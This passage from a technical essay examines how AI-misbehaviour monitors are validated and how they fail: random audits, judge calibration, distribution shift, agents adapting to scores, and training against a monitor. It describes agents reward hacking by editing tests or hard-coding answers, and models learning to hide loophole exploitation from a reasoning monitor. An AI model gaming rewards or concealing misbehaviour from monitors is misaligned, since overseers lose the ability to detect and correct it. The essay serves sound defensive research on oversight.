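Natural examples avoid that problem but reintroduce selection. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts, and METR found the natural cases through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of anomalous scores. The best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of reward hacking and sandbagging at a 5 percent false positive rate. If keyword searches tend to find cases that are also easy for a monitor to catch, its recall could be lower on cases that nobody has found.

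A random audit of unflagged traffic would address much of this. According to Anthropic's April update, researchers checking the monitors used in training chose some transcripts by random sampling or keyword search and saw few important misses. Without knowing how many transcripts were sampled at random, though, outsiders can't put an upper limit on the miss rate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among its tests, along with recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such audits can measure recall if they include a random sample of the traffic the monitors didn't flag. They need not take much reviewing. If Anthropic's researchers gave 10 of their 50 weekly reviews to random unflagged transcripts, they would read 520 in a year, slightly more than in the example audit.

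### Calibrating cheap scores with a few trusted labels

A random audit uses only the transcripts that people read. Calibration also uses the cheap scores on all the others. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, developed a version for comparing language models, or the same model with different prompts. A cheap judge gives every answer a score S, and a more trusted and expensive source gives a small random subset a label Y. From that subset, the method learns a function

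f(S, X) ≈ E[Y | S, X]

where X can include features such as the length of the answer. The fitted curve can rise or stay level as the judge's score rises, but it can't fall. The method then averages f over all the answers from each model to estimate how the trusted source would have rated that model. Length enters f to improve a prediction, so the objection to length as a control in a comparison of models doesn't apply.

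The main assumption is that a curve fitted on one model's answers is right on average for another's:

E[ Y − f(S, X) ] = 0 for the new model

This would fail if, for example, the new model had learned to flatter the judge. Landesberg and Narayan test it by collecting a few trusted labels for each new model and checking whether the average error is close to zero. If it isn't, they refit the curve or don't report a figure for that model.

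They tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with five model configurations. With trusted labels for 5 percent of the answers, it ranked 99 percent of pairs of configurations correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Its average accuracy across all the sample sizes they tried was 94 percent. Confidence intervals computed from the raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the calibrated intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time. The curve overrated one deliberately unhelpful configuration by 0.31, an error that the check detected.

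This experiment used GPT-5 as the trusted source, so the results show that a cheap judge can replace an expensive one. This is a weaker finding than showing that the cheap judge agrees with people or with the facts.

Landesberg and Narayan also tested importance weighting, which reuses one model's old answers to evaluate another. It weights each answer by how much more likely the new model was to write it than the old one. The best-known version ordered only 38 percent of pairs correctly, and a stabilised version 47 percent, about the same as guessing. The old model had rarely written the kind of answer that the new one usually writes, and weighting can't make up for missing examples. Weighting works much better in an audit, because the reviewers set the sampling probabilities and so know them exactly.

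Calibration is harder when the target is rare misbehaviour. Suppose a team calibrates the monitor on the original 10,000 transcripts, where 20 percent of flagged transcripts and 0.85 percent of unflagged ones were bad. A new model then misbehaves in 400 of 10,000 transcripts but hides it better, so the monitor catches only 120. With 480 false alarms, the monitor flags 600 transcripts, almost as many as before, and the calibrated estimate is about 200 bad transcripts, half the true number. An audit of 470 unflagged transcripts would find about 14 bad ones where the old calibration predicts 4, a clear warning that the calibration no longer holds. An audit of 50 would find only one or two on average, and could easily find none.

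The random audit is therefore worth keeping even when a team relies mainly on calibration. It requires no assumption about how the monitor's scores relate to misbehaviour, and the team can use some of its labels to fit the calibration curve and the rest to check it. If the scores are informative and the check passes, calibration gives a more precise estimate from the same number of human reviews.

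## When conditions change or the score is acted on

An ideal monitor can ignore the causal role of its inputs because it always computes the correct probability. A real monitor learns its probabilities from old transcripts, and some of those probabilities will be wrong once the agents, the tasks or the operator's decisions change. Causal structure then matters even for pure prediction, because it shows which probabilities a change will not affect.

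### Three changes to the test-file example

Suppose a team builds two monitors from the original transcripts, in which 5 percent of agents set out to cheat and 20 percent of test environments are broken. One monitor checks only whether the agent edited a test, and the other also checks whether the environment was broken. The table gives the correct probability of misbehaviour after an edit, in the original transcripts and after each of three separate changes.

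| What the monitor sees | Original | Broken environments rise to 60% | Misbehaviour rises to 10% | Cheating agents edit tests less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edit | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| An edit in a broken environment | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| An edit in a working environment | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

If a faulty software update breaks 60 percent of the environments, the edit-only monitor will still report 27 percent, about twice the true figure, because its estimate depends on the old share of broken environments. The monitor that also takes into account whether the environment is broken stays correct. Including this other cause of the edit therefore makes the monitor more accurate and less sensitive to changes in how many environments are broken.

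Both monitors become unreliable when agents misbehave in a different way. In the last column, cheating agents mostly hard-code the expected answers into the program. They now edit a test in 10 percent of working environments instead of 80 percent, and in 50 percent of broken ones instead of 90 percent. The better-informed monitor still gives a 68 percent probability of cheating when a test is edited in a working environment, but the true probability is 21 percent. The number of cheating agents that make no edit rises from 90 to 410 out of 500. Knowing the state of the environment doesn't help, because both monitors rely on the old link between cheating and editing.

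### Predicting causes from effects

A rise in misbehaviour is easier to deal with. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect. It assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect carries no information about how common the cause is, so that one can change without the other. A rule that predicts an effect from its cause should then still hold when the cause becomes more common, but a rule that predicts a cause from its effect generally won't.

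Their example of the latter is recognising a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention causes the image. Most monitoring has the same direction, since the intention to cheat comes before the edit. For such problems, Schölkopf and his co-authors recommend modelling how the cause Y produces the effect X, then applying Bayes' rule with the current base rate P′(Y):

P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P′(Y) / P′(X)

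In a working environment, an edit is 40 times as likely from a cheating agent as from an honest one. If the rate of misbehaviour doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the odds of misbehaviour before seeing the edit rise from 1:19 to 1:9. Multiplying the new odds by 40 gives 40:9, or a probability of 82 percent, without retraining the monitor.

The team can sometimes estimate the new base rate without labels. In the original example, agents edit a test in 82 percent of transcripts with misbehaviour and 11.6 percent of those without, which comes to 15.1 percent of all transcripts. If the overall share rises to 18.6 percent and only the rate of misbehaviour has changed, that rate must now be 10 percent. But a rise in broken environments from 20 to about 28 percent would produce the same overall share. The team has to work out which of the two changed, and here it could do so with a record of broken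 environments.

The independence assumption suits a natural process better than a new AI model, because training can change how often a model cheats and how it cheats at once, and then the old likelihoods no longer apply. Schölkopf and colleagues also assume that no hidden variable affects both the cause and the effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) extends the approach to predictors that use causes and effects together, as a monitor does when it reads both the prompt and the edit. It still requires that the change in conditions not act directly on the effects.

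A monitor could use only the causes of dishonesty and ignore its effects. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes is unaffected by changes elsewhere, provided its own mechanism stays the same. Such a monitor might therefore stay reliable, but it would have little more than the prompt to go on, so it could hardly tell honest transcripts from dishonest ones.

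### Removing the parts that vary

A less drastic approach is to remove only the unstable parts of a signal. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use a selection diagram, which is a causal graph with extra nodes marking the mechanisms that may differ from place to place. They take the example of a hospital that wants to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which nobody has recorded, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin:

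cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← local prescribing policy

cancer → chest pain ← aspirin

Aspirin use can explain why a cancer patient feels no pain, which should be true everywhere. It is also a sign that the patient smokes, but that link depends on local policy. Aspirin use is a collider between smoking and policy, so conditioning on it makes the diagnosis depend on the policy. Conditioning on chest pain has the same effect because pain is a descendant of aspirin use. The empty set is the only set of recorded variables that gives a stable prediction through ordinary conditioning.

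Their solution, graph surgery, treats aspirin use as if someone had assigned it:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

This keeps aspirin as an explanation for the pain, or its absence, and discards it as a clue to smoking.

A monitor could face the same structure. Suppose hard tasks tempt agents to cheat, and operators decide whether to let an agent edit tests partly by how hard the task is. Half the tasks are hard, and agents cheat on 10 percent of hard tasks and 2 percent of easy ones. One team gives permission on 80 percent of hard tasks and 20 percent of easy ones, while another does the reverse. With permission, cheating agents edit a test 90 percent of the time and honest ones 30 percent. After a permitted edit, the correct probability of cheating is 22 percent for the first team and 10 percent for the second. The surgery formula gives 16 percent for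 both, which is wrong for each team, but its error can't be large if a third team adopts another policy.

This loss of accuracy in familiar conditions also appears in the experiments. In simulations by Subbaswamy and colleagues, ordinary regression was best close to the training conditions and much worse far from them, while surgery's error stayed low throughout. On real bicycle rental data, where they had to guess the graph, surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests.

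If the target's base rate varies, surgery discards that rate and keeps only how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. This suggests that a monitor used in several settings should report a likelihood ratio, such as the 40 for an edit in a working environment, and each operator should combine it with a current local base rate. Turning the ratio into a probability without a base rate amounts to assuming that half of all agents cheat.

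Surgery does not help in the case shown in the last column of the table. If the way cheating leads to edits can vary arbitrarily, the method has to cut every arrow into the edit, including the one from misbehaviour, and every transcript then gets the base rate of 5 percent. To use the method, the analyst must also know the graph and which mechanisms will vary. An agent that finds a new way to cheat changes the mechanism that a monitor most depends on.

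### When an agent adapts to the score

Sometimes the score itself causes the change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on this problem, in which deploying a predictor with parameters θ produces a new distribution of data, D(θ). For example, credit applicants may rearrange their finances to suit the scoring formula. A monitor tested on old transcripts may therefore do badly on new ones, produced after its score begins to affect the agents.

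People can adapt to a score by improving rather than by cheating. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of an employer who ranks programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. Rewarding contributions improves the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but it only increases contributions if good programmers merely happen to contribute more.

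In their model, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises the score minus the cost of the change:

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

The improvement from a scoring rule f is the average true quality Y after people respond to the rule, minus the average before. The response is called improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

A score can encourage people to improve the target even if it uses only an effect of the target. Miller and colleagues give an example with the graph X → Y → Z, where Y is the target and the score depends only on Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people will change both, and Y will rise. Whether a signal encourages improvement therefore depends on how hard the changes are as well as on the signal's place in the graph. They also proved that any procedure for designing scores that reliably encourage improvement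 must solve a causal inference problem.

Suppose a laboratory trains an agent to avoid editing test files. The agent can do so by solving the task honestly or by cheating in a less visible way, and it will tend to learn whichever is easier. The useful signals are those that an agent can't easily change without changing its conduct. To identify them, the laboratory must know what causes each signal and how hard each alternative is for the agent, and it will rarely know either with confidence.

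*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) adds the objection that it can be meaningless to call an observed feature causal or non-causal, because people often change it by acting on something unobserved. Suspicious reasoning has this problem:

intent to cheat → suspicious reasoning ← skill at concealment

A fall in suspicious reasoning could mean less intent or more concealment, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) gives a learning method for cases where people's responses change both their features and their true outcomes, but the method still relies on distinguishing features that affect the outcome from those only correlated with it.

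### Acting on a judge's complaints

Feedback can do harm even when a system isn't strategic. Kumar and colleagues' experiments with fixed outputs showed how much a judge gains from the source document. They also let models revise their work in response to a judge. Their main test used 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 constraints that a program could check, such as limits on length. One judge saw only the response, and another also saw the instruction. In a control condition, the researchers simply told the model to revise. The model could always see the instruction.

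| After one revision | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from a judge without the material it needed | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Complaints from a judge with that material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Correct report of what had failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

When given the uninformed judge's complaints, the model fixed 90 failed constraints, close to the 98 it fixed when told only to revise. But it also broke 331 constraints it had already met, compared with 56 under the plain instruction. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else. In a three-round run on 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85 percent to 73, 71 and then 68 percent.

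The uninformed judge was an extreme case because it couldn't see the task at all. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as might happen if the constraints were in a separate system prompt. Acting on its complaints still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points. With a judge from a second model family, acting on complaints made without the relevant material again lowered scores on all three tasks, while acting on complaints made with it raised them.

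The harm is less clear outside instruction following. The uninformed judge did about as badly on the questions as the instruction to revise did. The instruction to revise was the worst option on arithmetic, perhaps because models tend to abandon correct answers when they have nothing new to check.

A judge's false complaint wastes time if someone only reads it, but it can create a new fault if a system acts on it. An automatic repair loop therefore needs a judge whose complaints are usually right, even if it misses some faults. Acting only on the uninformed judge's most serious complaint reduced the damage by about 60 percent.

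### Training against a signal

Training gives a system many more chances to adapt. When a developer rewards a model for a low monitor score, the model may learn to behave better, or it may learn to behave the same way while giving the monitor less to detect, which makes the signal less informative. Anwar and colleagues saw this in their tasks with a loophole. When the model was trained only to pass the tests on the coding task, 96 percent of its answers exploited the loophole, and a monitor that read its reasoning was right 92 percent of the time. Adding a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged honest reduced exploitation to 72 percent but cut the monitor's accuracy to 28 percent, the same as if it had called every answer honest.

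On the mathematics task and the formal translation task, the monitor's accuracy also fell sharply during training that didn't use its score, so pressure from the monitor wasn't the only cause of the decline.

Anwar and his co-authors tried to prevent this with an extra reward based on mutual information. For each prompt, the model makes 16 attempts. The reward for an attempt is roughly

log P(output | its own reasoning) − log [average of P(output | reasoning) over all 16 attempts]

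with every probability also conditional on the prompt. The reward is high when an answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from other attempts. A model that writes an innocent plan and then does something else should score badly. The method needs no labels for misbehaviour.

| Task | Loophole used, monitor reward only | Loophole used, with information reward | Monitor accuracy, monitor reward only | Monitor accuracy, with information reward |
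|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97% | 1% | 6% | 94% |
| Coding | 72% | 12% | 28% | 89% |
| Formal translation | 98% | 26% | 1% | 51% |

The fall in exploitation is impressive, but the gains in accuracy are weaker evidence that the signal improved. With the information reward, a monitor that called every answer honest would have been right 99, 88 and 74 percent of the time. The higher accuracy could therefore come almost entirely from the models cheating less, and it is little evidence of whether the monitor would catch the remaining cheating. Separate ratings of how fully the reasoning explained the answer are better evidence of a change in the signal itself. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rose from 1.7 to 2.6 for coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 for formal translation, but hardly at all for mathematics.

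In Miller and colleagues' terms, the information reward makes concealment more costly relative to honest work. But it measures how well the reasoning predicts the answer for the model itself, so reasoning that the model can use but the monitor can't understand would still earn the reward. Anwar and colleagues rarely saw this but acknowledge that it is possible. A developer who trains on a monitor's score should therefore keep a way to find misbehaviour without relying on that score, such as human review of randomly chosen transcripts.

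### Learning from data that earlier decisions shaped

Operators who act on a score also change the records they later learn from. Suppose an operator stops every agent that edits a test in a working environment, and the log records harm only from completed runs. The log will contain no harm after such edits, and a monitor retrained on it would learn to score those edits as safe.

Spiegler (2025), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, studies a related loop in which people estimate the effects of their choices from data that other people's choices produced. In his main example, parents wonder whether chess improves their children's mathematics. It has no effect, but the children who like chess are exactly those who are good at mathematics. Suppose a fifth of children like chess, and the harm of making a child play unwillingly is half the value of being good at mathematics. If only the children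 who like chess play, playing correlates perfectly with being good at mathematics, and parents who mistake this correlation for an effect will make every child play. The average loss per child is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times the value of being good at mathematics.

As unwilling children take up chess, however, the correlation weakens. If a share α of them play, the apparent benefit is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8α)

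The process settles when this equals the cost of 0.5, which happens when α is 0.25. The average loss is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1, a quarter of what it was. The parents still misread the correlation, but they have removed much of the evidence for their mistake by acting on it.

Whether equilibrium limits the damage in this way depends on what different people control for. Spiegler calls their sets of controls vertically ordered if they are nested, meaning that each person controls for everything that less-informed people control for. When the sets are nested and everyone has the same tastes, the loss in equilibrium is zero. The people with the most controls see that the action is useless and stop varying it, which leaves the next group with nothing to misread, and the same reasoning applies to each group after that. When tastes differ and the other variables are only markers of taste, the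 loss is at most γ(1 − γ), where γ is the share of people who like the action. In the chess example, that limit is 0.16.

The protection can disappear when the sets are not nested. Imagine firms that are profitable only if their finances and their technology are both good, each of which happens independently half the time. They can take a useless step that costs half as much as being profitable is worth. Half of them rely on a financial analyst, who recommends the step when finances are good, and half on a technical analyst, who recommends it when the technology is good:

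good finances → takes the step ← good technology

Among firms with good finances, two-thirds of those that took the step are profitable, but none of the others are. The financial analyst concludes that the step works, and the technical analyst makes the same mistake in reverse. Each analyst's advice creates the pattern that misleads the other, so the error can persist indefinitely, at an average loss of 0.25. If the technical analyst stopped using the data on technology, the sets of controls would be nested and the loss would fall to zero. Giving one group an additional control can therefore make everyone worse off.

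The same could happen to safety teams. One team might add a burdensome safeguard to agents on long tasks while another adds it to agents with network access, and both might judge its value from a shared log. Giving both teams all the recorded variables would make their controls nested, but this protects them fully only if no unrecorded preference affects when they use the safeguard.

Other assumptions in Spiegler's model fit AI monitoring less well. His decision-makers control only for variables fixed before the action, so the model doesn't cover post-treatment controls such as the reasoning or the number of steps. The reassuring results describe a steady state, but developers may replace an AI model before the data reach one. His outcomes also follow fixed rules, whereas an agent in training may change its behavior in response to the score. The most transferable part of his work is the warning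 that a useless safeguard can look effective because of how other people chose to use it.

Unlike the parents in the model, developers can also measure the safeguard's effect by assigning it at random in a small share of low-risk runs. In Spiegler's model, well-informed people can reduce other people's errors by acting in ways that weaken the misleading correlation. Randomised runs could likewise reduce errors by other teams that learn from the log, and would reduce them further if the log recorded which runs were randomised.
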